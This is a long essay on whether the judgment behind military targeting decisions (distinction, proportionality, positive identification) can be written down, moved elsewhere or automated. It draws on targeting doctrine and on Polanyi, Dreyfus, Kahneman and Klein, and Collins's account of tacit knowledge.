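# Collective tacit knowledge and military targeting: can the judgment be separated from the people who practise it?

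## How targeting decisions are made and what it would mean to detach the judgment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), define military targeting as the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, point out that this process begins well before any use of force and runs from the top of government down to the operator on the battlefield, although in everyday speech "targeting" means the strike itself.

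Armed forces have written down much of this process, but whether they could write down all of it is a harder question. Explicit knowledge is what people can pass on in words, figures, diagrams or code. Tacit knowledge is what they use but have not stated, or cannot state, in full. Some philosophers hold that every skill has a tacit part. The sociologist Harry Collins adds that one kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to groups, and that a person has it only by taking part in a group whose changing practice settles what counts as correct. If Collins is right, and if decisions about whom to attack draw on such knowledge, then some of the judgment that protects civilians exists only among the people who make those decisions together, train newcomers and correct one another. Moving the judgment elsewhere would then mean losing part of it.

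### What the law and the orders require

An attack has to satisfy the law of war and also the orders that each military issues to its own members.

Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, means telling lawful targets from people and things that no one may attack. If one lorry carries shells to an artillery battery and another on the same road carries flour to a bakery, a gunner may fire only on the first. A thing's status can change within an hour. A school that enemy troops have occupied becomes a lawful target if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that it may stop being one when the troops leave. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

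Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A lone mortar crew in a full market is a lawful target, but dropping a heavy bomb on it would still be unlawful. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians in an otherwise lawful attack. A planner who could bomb a factory at noon or at midnight with the same military result picks the hour when the workers are at home.

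Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For instance, a commander may forbid all air strikes on houses even where the law would permit some. Positive identification is the degree of certainty a force must have that a target is lawful before attacking it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tie it to observation and analysis of the target's characteristics. If a drone crew follows a gunman from an arms store and loses sight of him under trees, it must confirm that the man who walks out on the far side is the same one.

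Soldiers under threat also work with the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent". In American usage, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own side, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. A man who fires at a patrol has committed a hostile act, but a driver who speeds up as he approaches a checkpoint may be showing hostile intent, or his brakes may have failed.

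Restraint means holding fire, or using less force, when more would be possible and perhaps lawful. For example, a sniper has a clear and lawful shot at an enemy courier but lets him go, though no rule requires it, because killing him in front of the whole village would do more harm than the message he carries.

These definitions are short, and most of the difficulty comes from single words such as "excessive", which has no unit of measurement, and "imminent", which has no fixed length of time.

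### One strike, from nomination to review

Suppose that an enemy armoured brigade draws its fuel from a depot at the edge of a town. The depot is invented, but the targeting steps follow American doctrine and the very similar NATO cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes the NATO cycle, drawing on documents, courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

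The joint force commander, who is in charge of land, sea and air forces together, begins by stating the operation's purpose, such as halting the brigade before it reaches a river. The commander also sets priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides which approvals to delegate. In a NATO operation, the member governments have already approved the broad sets of targets through the North Atlantic Council.

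Intelligence analysts then study the brigade's fuel supply as a system, from refinery to road tanker, and look for the point where damage would matter most. According to Ekelhof, intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This analysis can take many months and call for outside expertise. In her example, a strike on the wrong part of a refinery might start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair.

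An analyst nominates the depot and opens a file on it. Colleagues vet the file, checking whether the depot really supplies this brigade or only heats the town. The target then goes to validation, where the legal adviser's opinion weighs heavily. Ekelhof lists questions for this stage, including whether the target fits the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and how much harm to civilians is likely. Staff also ask what would happen if they left the target alone, and they check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A targeting board discusses the case, with legal, political and other advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces and of the allied nations. The commander approves the target, rejects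 it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives.

Weapons specialists next work out which munition, and how many, would destroy the fuel tanks and leave the street behind them standing. Trained and certified staff carry out a collateral damage estimation, a written procedure for predicting civilian harm and determining who may approve the strike. If the concern about civilian harm exceeds the regional command's limit, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose procedure this is, forbid anyone to settle such a decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

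Once the commander has approved the final list, an air unit is assigned to attack the depot. Its pilots plan the attack in detail and, on the day, check again that the depot's location and use still match the file. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must break off. A soldier on the ground who can see the gate may be the only person to notice that the tankers in the yard belong to the town's fire brigade.

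After the strike, analysts assess whether the bombs hit, whether the depot still works, how the munitions performed, what civilian damage followed, and whether to attack again. Ekelhof warns that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, and someone may have to go and look. The results go back to the commander and shape the next round.

No one in this sequence judges the whole. The pilot releases the bomb on the basis of a file that he can only partly check, and the analyst who wrote it will probably never see the street. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that human control over the trigger pull of autonomous weapons would not protect civilians adequately on its own, and it called for safeguards in targeting, policy and testing as well. Similarly, most of what makes the depot strike discriminate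 took place days earlier, in exchanges between people.

### When there are minutes or seconds

Planners call the strike on the depot deliberate targeting because they knew of the target and scheduled an action against it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, usually within the current 24 hours. The crew and staff then run a shortened sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons may complete nearly all of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of diligence here but accept that staff may know a target in less detail. For a time-sensitive target, such as an enemy leader whose location has just come to light, the commander may also accept more risk. The Joint Chiefs advise doing as much of the coordination and deciding as possible in advance, so people make a good part of the judgment in a fast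 strike before it begins.

The pace of operations complicates the contrast. Tollast and two colleagues estimate that a counter-terrorism campaign might bring a planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic ones a day, while industrial warfare can bring hundreds of targets daily. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, more than one a minute. Decades of collected data made that rate possible, so the figure does not show that anyone chose a target in a minute. But the rate leaves little time for checks that can only be made on the day, such as whether the troops are still in the school. The UK Defence Journal reports that the same three authors dispute a principle of the team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors and weapons. They argue that legal and ethical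 checks cannot make a targeting cycle faster.

In 1994, American fighter pilots policing northern Iraq under Operation Provide Comfort mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites this as one of many incidents in which people misread information about a suspected target, and describes time pressure as one of the biggest problems in such cases.

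A soldier at a checkpoint with a car coming towards him is at the far end of this range. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it has no elaborate targeting process and involves less planning time and fewer policy constraints. The soldier has no board or lawyer to consult. Whatever he knows about how hostile intent looks on that road at that time of day comes from training and from patrols with his unit.

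### Four ways to detach the judgment

Detaching the judgment means moving it out of the community of practitioners who make targeting decisions together, without losing what made it good. It could be moved to any of four places.

One way to detach the judgment would be to write a text that outsiders can follow. It would succeed if outsiders with only the text decided as experienced staff do. Existing doctrine does not attempt this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff order commanders to follow their publication except when, "in the judgment of the commander", exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. NATO doctrine, as quoted by Ekelhof, "requires judgment in application". *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), from the US Marine Corps, offers a foundation on which Marines can develop their own unit's process. All three publications are for trained readers, so they are only weak evidence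 that a fuller text for outsiders would fail.

The judgment could also go with an individual who learns it in a group and then works alone. The American Joint Targeting School commits to ensuring that every graduate has the knowledge, skills and proficiencies in its written training standards (*Joint Targeting Staff Course* syllabus, 2026). A graduate whose next post has no other targeting staff keeps all of that, at least for a time. But if the standard for good judgment is held by a group that keeps revising it, he will go on applying an outdated version, with nobody there to tell him it has changed.

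Another organisation, such as an ally or a newly trained partner army, might take over the judgment, but its practitioners would have their own habits. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine until a new edition replaced it in 2021, records national reservations. Italy maintained that the requirement always to acquire positive identification during mission planning and execution applies only to dynamic targeting. Germany wanted it made clear that a place may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it would not necessarily break the law. These allies read the same text differently, but they could state the difference in a few lines. A difference that neither side had noticed would not have led to a reservation.

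Finally, engineers could build the judgment into a machine. For some narrow tasks they did so decades ago. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that broad definitions of autonomous weapons cover the close-in guns that most navies use to stop incoming missiles. A US Department of Defense directive, quoted by Heller (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input after activation, even if an operator can override it. A missile on course for a ship raises few questions about civilian status, but a man with a spade beside a road at night raises several, so success against missiles is little evidence that a machine could judge his status.

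The answer may depend on where the judgment is moved, because each move leaves something different behind. A text reaches people who lack the training. An officer posted alone has the training but no one to correct him. The members of a partner army correct one another, but perhaps towards a different standard. A machine has neither training in a unit nor colleagues, but its builders can fit it to records of past decisions without putting the rule into words, and it may reproduce a pattern that no practitioner has described. Someone could therefore consistently believe that good judgment survives when an officer is posted elsewhere but not when it is written down in a manual.

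### The two opposed answers

According to one view, good judgment can be specified with enough effort, because practitioners act for reasons and reasons can be put into words. Anything still unstated is work yet to be done. Weapons staff, for example, now predict the effect of a bomb on a building from tested models, whereas their predecessors had to rely far more on experience. There is also a moral argument for specifying judgment, since no court, parliament or recruit can check a standard that its holders cannot state. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, comes fairly close to this view. Roorda holds that states may lawfully use weapons programmed to perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if they follow steps like NATO's and humans still make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Because of that large condition, Roorda does not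 claim that everything can be specified. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute, argues in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that digital systems with artificial intelligence could raise targeting capacity more than tenfold without more human staff, though it too asks for a change of mindset.

The opposing view is that some of the judgment exists only while a group practises it. Someone has to apply a rule to the case at hand, and a second rule about how to apply the first would also have to be applied. At some point people just see that the harm would be excessive or that the driver is a threat. On this view, what makes their judgment correct is the continuing agreement and correction of others who do the same work. When refugees fill the town, the unit changes its sense of what a suspicious vehicle looks like before anyone amends the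 manual. Ekelhof supports part of this view. She argues that doctrine, like the laws of armed conflict, needs professionals to interpret it, and that an understanding of targeting must include their experience. She does not claim that the interpretation belongs to the group rather than to each experienced officer separately, and the two views disagree on that further claim.

Both views face difficulties. Those who think the judgment can be specified must explain why the writers of doctrine, who had every reason to be complete, so often leave the last step to the commander. Those who place the standard in the group must accept that a group can go wrong together, since a unit can train newcomers to shoot too readily as effectively as it can train them to hold fire. Agreement with colleagues therefore cannot be all that makes a judgment good. Outsiders must be able to criticise a unit's practice,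 and for that they need a standard they can at least partly understand without having served in the unit.

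## Polanyi and Dreyfus on skill that cannot be fully stated

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, is the main source of the idea that people can never fully put their skills into words. His best-known line, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is "we can know more than we can tell". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, later described the stages by which a person gains a skill of this kind. Their examples are mostly individuals, such as a cyclist or a pilot, and several writers who now defend human judgment in war against automation also reason from individuals.

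### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguished between being aware of something by attending to it and being aware of it by relying on it while attending to something else. A blindfolded man feeling his way with a stick at first notices only the jerks against his hand. With practice, he feels the stick hitting objects at its far end and stops noticing the jerks, though he still relies on them. Polanyi called the man's awareness of the objects focal and his awareness of the jerks subsidiary. The subsidiary awareness is tacit because the man cannot say which jerks he relied on.

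Nobody can focus on something and use it to attend to something else at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses, and someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound finds that it stops meaning anything.

Recognising a face works like this too. We recognise an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description we could give would fit millions of other people. The British police of Polanyi's day had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. The drone crew that has to confirm whether the man leaving the trees is the gunman who entered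 them may face a similar difficulty. An analyst might recognise him by his walk and still be unable to write a description that a colleague on the next shift could use.

Such knowledge passes from one person to another mainly through practice under a teacher. Medical students read the symptoms of a disease in textbooks, but Polanyi thought this useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. A teacher can point at examples, but the pupil has to work out for himself what they mean, and if he succeeds he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) Polanyi compared this to apprenticeship. By watching and copying, an apprentice picks up rules of the craft that the master does not know he follows.

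Polanyi accepted that the clues behind a skill can be identified. In one experiment he cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables without being able to say which ones, but such clues are easy to see once someone has identified them. A patient doctrine writer could therefore list many of the clues an experienced analyst relies on. Polanyi argued that such a list would not replace the skill, because a reader would still have to put the clues back together. He also held that understanding any statement is a tacit act, so a reader would bring something to the list that it did not contain. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) applied the same thought to science, where he found no rules for arriving at a good idea and no firm rules for verifying or refuting it.

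This last argument is too general to show which parts of targeting are hard to write down. If all understanding is tacit, a railway timetable depends on tacit knowledge as much as a targeting manual does, yet strangers use timetables successfully every day.

### The bicycle formula

Polanyi's most famous example is a formula. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, a paper on research into motor skills, quotes it. A cyclist who is tipping to one side must steer a curve towards that side, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance:

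r ∝ v² / α

A rider leaning at an angle α stays up if the turn's sideways acceleration, v²/r, equals g tan α, where v is the speed, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Hence r = v² / (g tan α), and for small angles tan α is nearly equal to α in radians. At 18 kilometres an hour and a lean of six degrees, the radius is about 24 metres. At twice the speed and the same lean, it is about 97 metres.

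Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is true of a steady turn, but it is useless to a child learning to ride. She would have to measure her lean, calculate how sharply to turn and steer accordingly before she fell, and she would still not know how to hold her arms.

Gourlay objects that Polanyi went further and supposed that cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. He cites a 1988 study by Doyle, one of the few on how people ride. Most riders believe that they begin a turn by moving the handlebars in the direction they want to go, but the tracks of wet tyres show that the front wheel first turns briefly the other way. Both the riders and Polanyi were therefore wrong about how cyclists steer. Gourlay adds that many researchers no longer think the brain stores rules or programs for movement. They explain coordination by the physical properties of a body in its surroundings, and if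 they are right, there may be no tacit rule for the cyclist to know.

The tyre tracks matter to anyone who hopes to write doctrine by interviewing experts. An analyst who is good at spotting lookouts will sincerely explain how she does it, but her explanation may be as mistaken as the cyclists'. A rule based on it could match most of her past decisions and then fail in a case where her real method differs from the one she described. Anyone can see that a cyclist who is wrong about steering still stays upright, and an analyst who cannot explain her method needs comparable proof that it works.

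### From novice to expert, in the cockpit and at the screen

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) wrote *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which wanted to know how to train aircrew. They argued that learners move from abstract rules towards concrete experience. Their evidence was mostly what performers had said about themselves: an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a psychologist's study of how players see a chessboard, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They also cited one experiment in which 22 of 24 people correctly tested a logical rule about stamps on sealed envelopes, and only seven did so when the rule concerned arbitrary symbols. But the stages rest on self-description, which the wet tyre tracks give some reason to distrust.

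The Dreyfus brothers illustrated the first four of their five stages of skill with pilots. They gave no example from targeting, so suppose that a trainee is learning to identify targets on drone video.

A novice learns features that anyone can pick out without experience, and rules for acting on them. The novice pilot reads the instruments, sees how far the horizon has tilted and moves the controls to suit. The trainee counts a tank's road wheels, six on each side for a Russian T-72 and seven for a German Leopard 2, and reports the type given on her recognition chart. To improve, a novice needs to check her behaviour against the rule or have an instructor do it.

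Competence comes after much experience with real situations. The learner now sees recurring patterns, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus call aspects. They hold that a teacher can convey aspects only through clear examples, never by listing features. A competent pilot recognises that the aircraft is close to stalling or too high on its approach. After her instructor has stopped the video many times to point out examples, the trainee sees a man keeping watch where she used to see a man standing at a corner. She has guidelines for such patterns but gives them all equal weight.

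At the stage of proficiency, the performer sees the whole situation in terms of a goal, so some patterns begin to matter more than others. A pilot intent on landing attends to his position on the approach and ignores the ground beyond the runway, but that ground becomes crucial if the approach goes badly and he considers climbing away for another attempt. If the trainee is looking for whoever attacked a patrol yesterday, a man digging at the roadside stands out and the children near him are background. If she is asking whom a strike would hurt, she sees the children first. A pilot's goal of landing safely is rarely in dispute, but an analyst's goal comes from a commander, so what she notices depends partly on what someone else told her to look for.

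An expert has met so many situations that she responds to each new one without following a rule. Pilots told the Dreyfus brothers that at this stage they no longer feel that they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying, and that a pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing flies worse. Similarly, a trained analyst sees at once that the men in the field are mending a pump. If the legal adviser then asks for her reasons, she has to go back over the clues one by one, and on this theory her judgment is weakest when she does so. Targeting procedure still requires her to state her reasons, because colleagues must vet the file before a board considers it.

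In the last stage, mastery, the expert is at times so absorbed that she stops monitoring her own performance and surpasses her usual level. Such absorption may be desirable in a pilot or a pianist, but few commanders would want it in someone who recommends strikes.

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, kept the model's five stages, from novice to expert. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add mastery as a sixth for the highly motivated. They also repeat an older claim that experts, as long as nothing unusual happens, neither work through problems nor choose between options, but "do what normally works". The claim depends heavily on that condition, which may not hold in targeting. An analyst has learned from situations in the last war or the last valley, and the enemy has reasons to make the next one different.

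Hubert Dreyfus had been using similar reasoning against artificial intelligence since 1965. The programs of that period stored symbols that stood for facts and combined them by rules. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, a law article on autonomous weapons, recounts Dreyfus's argument that human know-how also draws on interests, feelings and bodily capacities that no programmer could spell out as facts. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, he held that machines that learn by adjusting themselves through feedback could not reach expert behaviour either. In his last writing on the subject, he said a successful machine would need a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pains and cultural background, because these determine what we find significant.

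Chess is evidence against the wider version of this argument. The Dreyfus brothers used it as an example of intuitive expertise, yet computers without bodies have beaten world champions at it since 1997. Later programs learned it by playing against themselves, and nobody wrote down what they learned. Harry Collins replies to Dreyfus that bodily skill is no barrier to machines and that the obstacle lies elsewhere. In 1980 the brothers were more cautious about what goes on in the brain. They conceded that no argument in principle ruled out stored abstract rules, and said only that no experimental evidence supported the idea.

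### Whether targeting gives the feedback that intuition needs

The 1980 model has no test for telling real skill from intuitions that are quick and confident but wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed one in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that skilled intuition requires surroundings with regular cues and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not. Confidence is no guide, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals may be expert in some tasks of a job and not in others, and may not know which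 are which.

Some targeting tasks meet both conditions better than others. Identifying a tank meets them fairly well, because factories make tanks alike and an instructor who knows the answer can correct a mistake at once. Judging what a bomb will do to a building often meets them too, since the crew can see the damage within minutes.

Judging whether a man is a fighter or a civilian is much harder to learn in this way. The cues vary from one district to the next, and fighters who find that digging at night draws fire may start digging at noon. Feedback may never come, because harm to civilians can be invisible from the air, as Ekelhof warned, and on enemy ground there may be nobody to send to check. If the analyst takes four men with a pipe for a mortar crew and nobody visits the site, she will remember them as a mortar crew, and the case will join the stock of situations on which her expertise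 rests. She will then judge the next four men with a pipe the same way, faster and with less doubt but no more accurately.

Feedback can also be false. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands. A unit would confirm its own judgment in much the same way if it counted every man killed at a target as an enemy because he was there.

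If an analyst holds fire and the suspect attacks a patrol the next day, everyone hears about it, but if he was a farmer, nobody learns that she was right. Mistaken strikes are also hard to recognise from the air. Practice under these conditions could push a careful analyst towards striking more readily, even if nobody intended it. A soldier at a checkpoint decides in seconds but may be better placed to learn, because he can walk up to the car and find a weapon or a family. He will have few such lessons, though, and his mistakes harm other people.

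The size of the problem depends on how often armies investigate their strikes. When an army sends people to strike sites, talks to survivors and reports back to the analysts who built the target files, it also trains those analysts. Faster targeting makes this harder. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, mention an American goal in 2025 of 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets, and it is hard to imagine investigators keeping up. Simulated shooting can give quick feedback, but whoever designs the exercise has decided the right answers in advance.

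A visit to the site can show that a strike killed ten civilians when the planners expected two, but no investigation could establish whether either number was excessive for the advantage gained.

### Individual intuition in current military writing

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (July 2026) ask how a commander should use software whose workings nobody can follow. They start from Aristotle and cite neither Polanyi nor Dreyfus, but their ideal commander closely resembles the Dreyfus expert with good character added. She sees what a situation calls for without applying a formula. Software might correctly mark an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, a sight that has made real soldiers hesitate to shoot.

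Wood and Rebera's most original proposal is to treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue, overload and distress use up. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She may do so only if she expects that she would otherwise run out of judgment before the critical decisions were over, and no transparent system, subordinate or superior could relieve her. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks and finishes the day well above zero delegated too early. This standard is meant to stop her skills from decaying, but it leaves her with no judgment in reserve for an attack at midnight. A tired person is also badly placed to judge how tired she is. Wood and Rebera partly address this by having superiors withdraw decisions from subordinates who lack the judgment to make them, and they value fixed rules as a check on snap intuitions.

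They also claim that people have capacities for judgment that no machine has, arguing that if anyone could codify these capacities, someone probably would already have coded them into the systems. The history of chess programs makes this a weak inference, because a program can learn from examples, or from its own play, things that nobody managed to codify.

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, worry that officers who repeatedly accept a machine's recommendations may lose the ability to judge, even while their decisions improve. Their article in the *InterAgency Journal* also draws on Aristotle, who held that a person becomes just by doing just acts. Practical wisdom grows through repeated deliberation, and accepting recommendations can become a habit too. They recommend that officers learn staff work both with and without software. The Dreyfus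 brothers had similarly warned trainers in 1980 that an aid which improves performance at one stage can hold a learner back from the next. Ringquist and Thompson illustrate the pace of automated targeting with Israeli operations in Gaza, where they say staff treated the software's output as a recommendation to strike within twenty seconds or less. They expressly decline to judge whether the leaders involved lost any skill, so their warning remains a prediction.

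Kalpouzos argues that most legal debate on autonomous weapons, by asking whether a machine could comply with the rules, already treats the rules as something a programmer could encode. He wants lawyers to defend a law of war that depends on judgment in particular situations, including imagination and emotion. He extends Dreyfus's critique to deep learning, in which programs learn from large numbers of examples, and says that these programs imitate thought without thinking. He also claimed that artificial intelligence had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks. That was open to dispute in 2020 and is plainly out of date now, but his case for keeping proportionality in human hands does not depend on it. He cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who holds that disagreements about proportionality are substantive and do not arise from vague wording. If Haque is right, two experienced and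 decent commanders may disagree about the same strike without either having misperceived anything.

All three articles argue from philosophy or legal theory, and none compares the decisions of experienced commanders with those of novices, rule-followers or machines.

### Who decides what counts as doing it well

The Dreyfus report uses flying, chess and a second language as its examples, and success means something different in each. A pilot who misjudges a landing can crash. In chess, the rules determine who has won. A language learner speaks well if other speakers accept what he says, and if they change their usage, he has to change his. The Dreyfus brothers describe all three learners as coming to respond appropriately, but they do not ask who decides what is appropriate for the language learner.

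Targeting resembles flying in that some judgments depend on physical facts, such as whether a depot held fuel. It resembles language in that others depend at least partly on what people answerable for such decisions would accept, such as whether the harm to the street behind the depot was excessive, or whether a driver's behaviour was threatening enough to justify a shot. An account of how one analyst learns to make these judgments quickly does not explain what makes her judgments correct, or who would tell her if they stopped being so.

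Polanyi came closer to the question than the Dreyfus brothers did. In *Personal Knowledge* he wrote that to learn by example is to submit to authority, because the apprentice has to trust the master before he can understand him. In an army, the master's authority comes partly from rank. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to recognise which subordinates judge well, which assumes that the superiors already share a sound standard. Ringquist and Thompson quote Army doctrine that understanding a situation takes "collective wisdom and judgment", but then discuss the wisdom of the individual commander. Kalpouzos does take up the collective side, reporting an objection that Collins made in a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book on computers. Collins thought that Dreyfus had paid too little attention to the social setting of people, computers and the concepts people use, and that there had never been a stable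 body of knowledge for a programmer to enter into a machine.

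## Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins had been studying scientists at work for about twenty years when he complained that Dreyfus had neglected the social setting of knowledge. His own account of tacit knowledge began in physics laboratories, where capable people could not get new equipment to work by following the published descriptions.

### Copying a laser

In the 1970s, seven British laboratories were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design of gas laser that American laboratories already had running. Collins visited six of them. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) quotes his main finding that no scientist built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had also learned something crucial by meeting and talking to other people. Even a scientist who already had a working laser found it surprisingly hard to build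 a second like it.

The wire to the laser's upper electrode, which the builders called the top lead, helps to explain why. A TEA laser (the letters stand for "transversely excited atmospheric") sends a sudden pulse of current through gas at ordinary air pressure. If the current builds up too slowly, it tends to collapse into a single spark, and no laser light comes out. How fast it builds up depends on inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose any change in its current. At the moment the pulse begins, the current rises at the rate

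dI/dt = V / L

where I is the current, t is time, V is the voltage and L is the inductance. A longer wire has more inductance. If the top lead accounts for most of L, doubling its length roughly halves the rate at which the current rises, so the lead has to be short. In the early days the builders did not necessarily know this. They copied lasers that worked, and the short lead came with the rest of the design. A circuit diagram would not have told them, because it normally shows what a wire connects and not how long it is.

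Thornton doubts that the short lead was anyone's knowledge, since the builders were not responding to its length. Either way, the case is a warning to anyone who reforms an experienced group. A targeting staff might, for example, habitually read each file aloud before a strike, which happens to catch errors. A reformer who wanted the staff to work faster could abolish the habit because nobody could say what it was for.

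The laser study does not show that written instructions must fail. Once someone had noticed the lead, a single line of text could give its length. Collins later accepted this in a reply to two reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), writing that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was unstated for no deep reason and that his earlier writings had mixed different kinds of tacit knowledge together.

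The builders could also see whether a laser worked, an advantage many practitioners lack. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, the sociologist Trevor Pinch (2013) finds a tension between Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge as something real that a person has or lacks and his emphasis elsewhere on how scientists construct agreement about results. Both views apply to targeting, where the correctness of some judgments depends on physical facts and that of others on what people accept.

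### What happens when practice stops

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked what would happen to a skill if the people who had it stopped practising. They drew on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and concluded that designing these weapons depends heavily on knowledge held by people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If design work ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, the world would, in an important though qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who later wanted them would have to reinvent a good deal instead of copying it.

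In The Independent, the two recalled that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had badly misjudged this. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

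By 1995 the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon for three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that fewer and fewer designers would have seen a weapon through to a full test, yet those who remained would have to judge whether the inevitable changes in ageing warheads mattered. The designers could go on meeting, training newcomers and correcting one another, but they could no longer check their judgments against a test explosion. Analysts are in much the same position when nobody investigates their strikes.

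The argument has limits, because successors would still know that a bomb is possible and would still have the published physics. Nobody has tested the prediction directly, since no nuclear power has dismissed its designers and later tried to start again. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote before Collins separated his three kinds of tacit knowledge, and much of what a bomb designer leaves unsaid may, like the length of the top lead, be something that could be written down. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) nevertheless counts the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with changes to materials, skills and institutions, among the things that would make it hard for a state to rearm.

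### Three reasons why knowledge stays unstated

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) set out to separate kinds of tacit knowledge that he had previously mixed up, and found that he first had to work out what explicit knowledge is. He begins with strings, his term for physical things that carry a pattern, such as ink on a page or sound waves in the air. A string has no meaning until someone interprets it. Knowledge is explicit if people can pass it on using strings in the right circumstances.

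Collins lists four ways of making something explicit. A person can give a longer account of it, convert it into another form (such as a coded message into plain English), build a machine that does it, or explain it scientifically. He sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what prevents it from being made explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but have not. They may be keeping a secret, they may never have noticed what they do, or they may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins calls the last of these "mismatched saliences". An experienced analyst may not mention that the bakery's lorries leave at four each morning, because everyone on her shift has known it for months. Anyone could make a given piece of this knowledge explicit by asking the right question, but Collins does not expect people to make all of it explicit, because there will always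 be something nobody has noticed yet.

In practice it is hard to tell whether an expert cannot state her knowledge or would prefer not to. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, suggests studying how people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in disputes, because workers and professions have relied on it in labour conflicts and to protect their autonomy. Armed forces also have an interest in telling outsiders that only people who were there could understand a decision. An investigator should therefore ask for the reasons even when told that the judgment cannot be put into words, and should check that claim.

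Somatic tacit knowledge is what a trained body and brain can do without the person being able to say how. Collins's main example is balancing on a bicycle. Nobody can ride by following Polanyi's steering formula, but Collins thinks this is only because of how human bodies and brains happen to work. On the Moon, where a bicycle would fall more slowly, a rider might have time to apply the formula.

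A cyclist who does not steer topples roughly like a pole standing on its end. If the weight is at height h, a small lean grows nearly threefold in about √(h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre, this takes about a third of a second on Earth and about four fifths of a second on the Moon. Even on the Moon, the fall may be too fast for a person applying a formula, but speed is the only obstacle. A robot with quicker reactions could use the formula, so Collins holds that scientists and engineers can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit.

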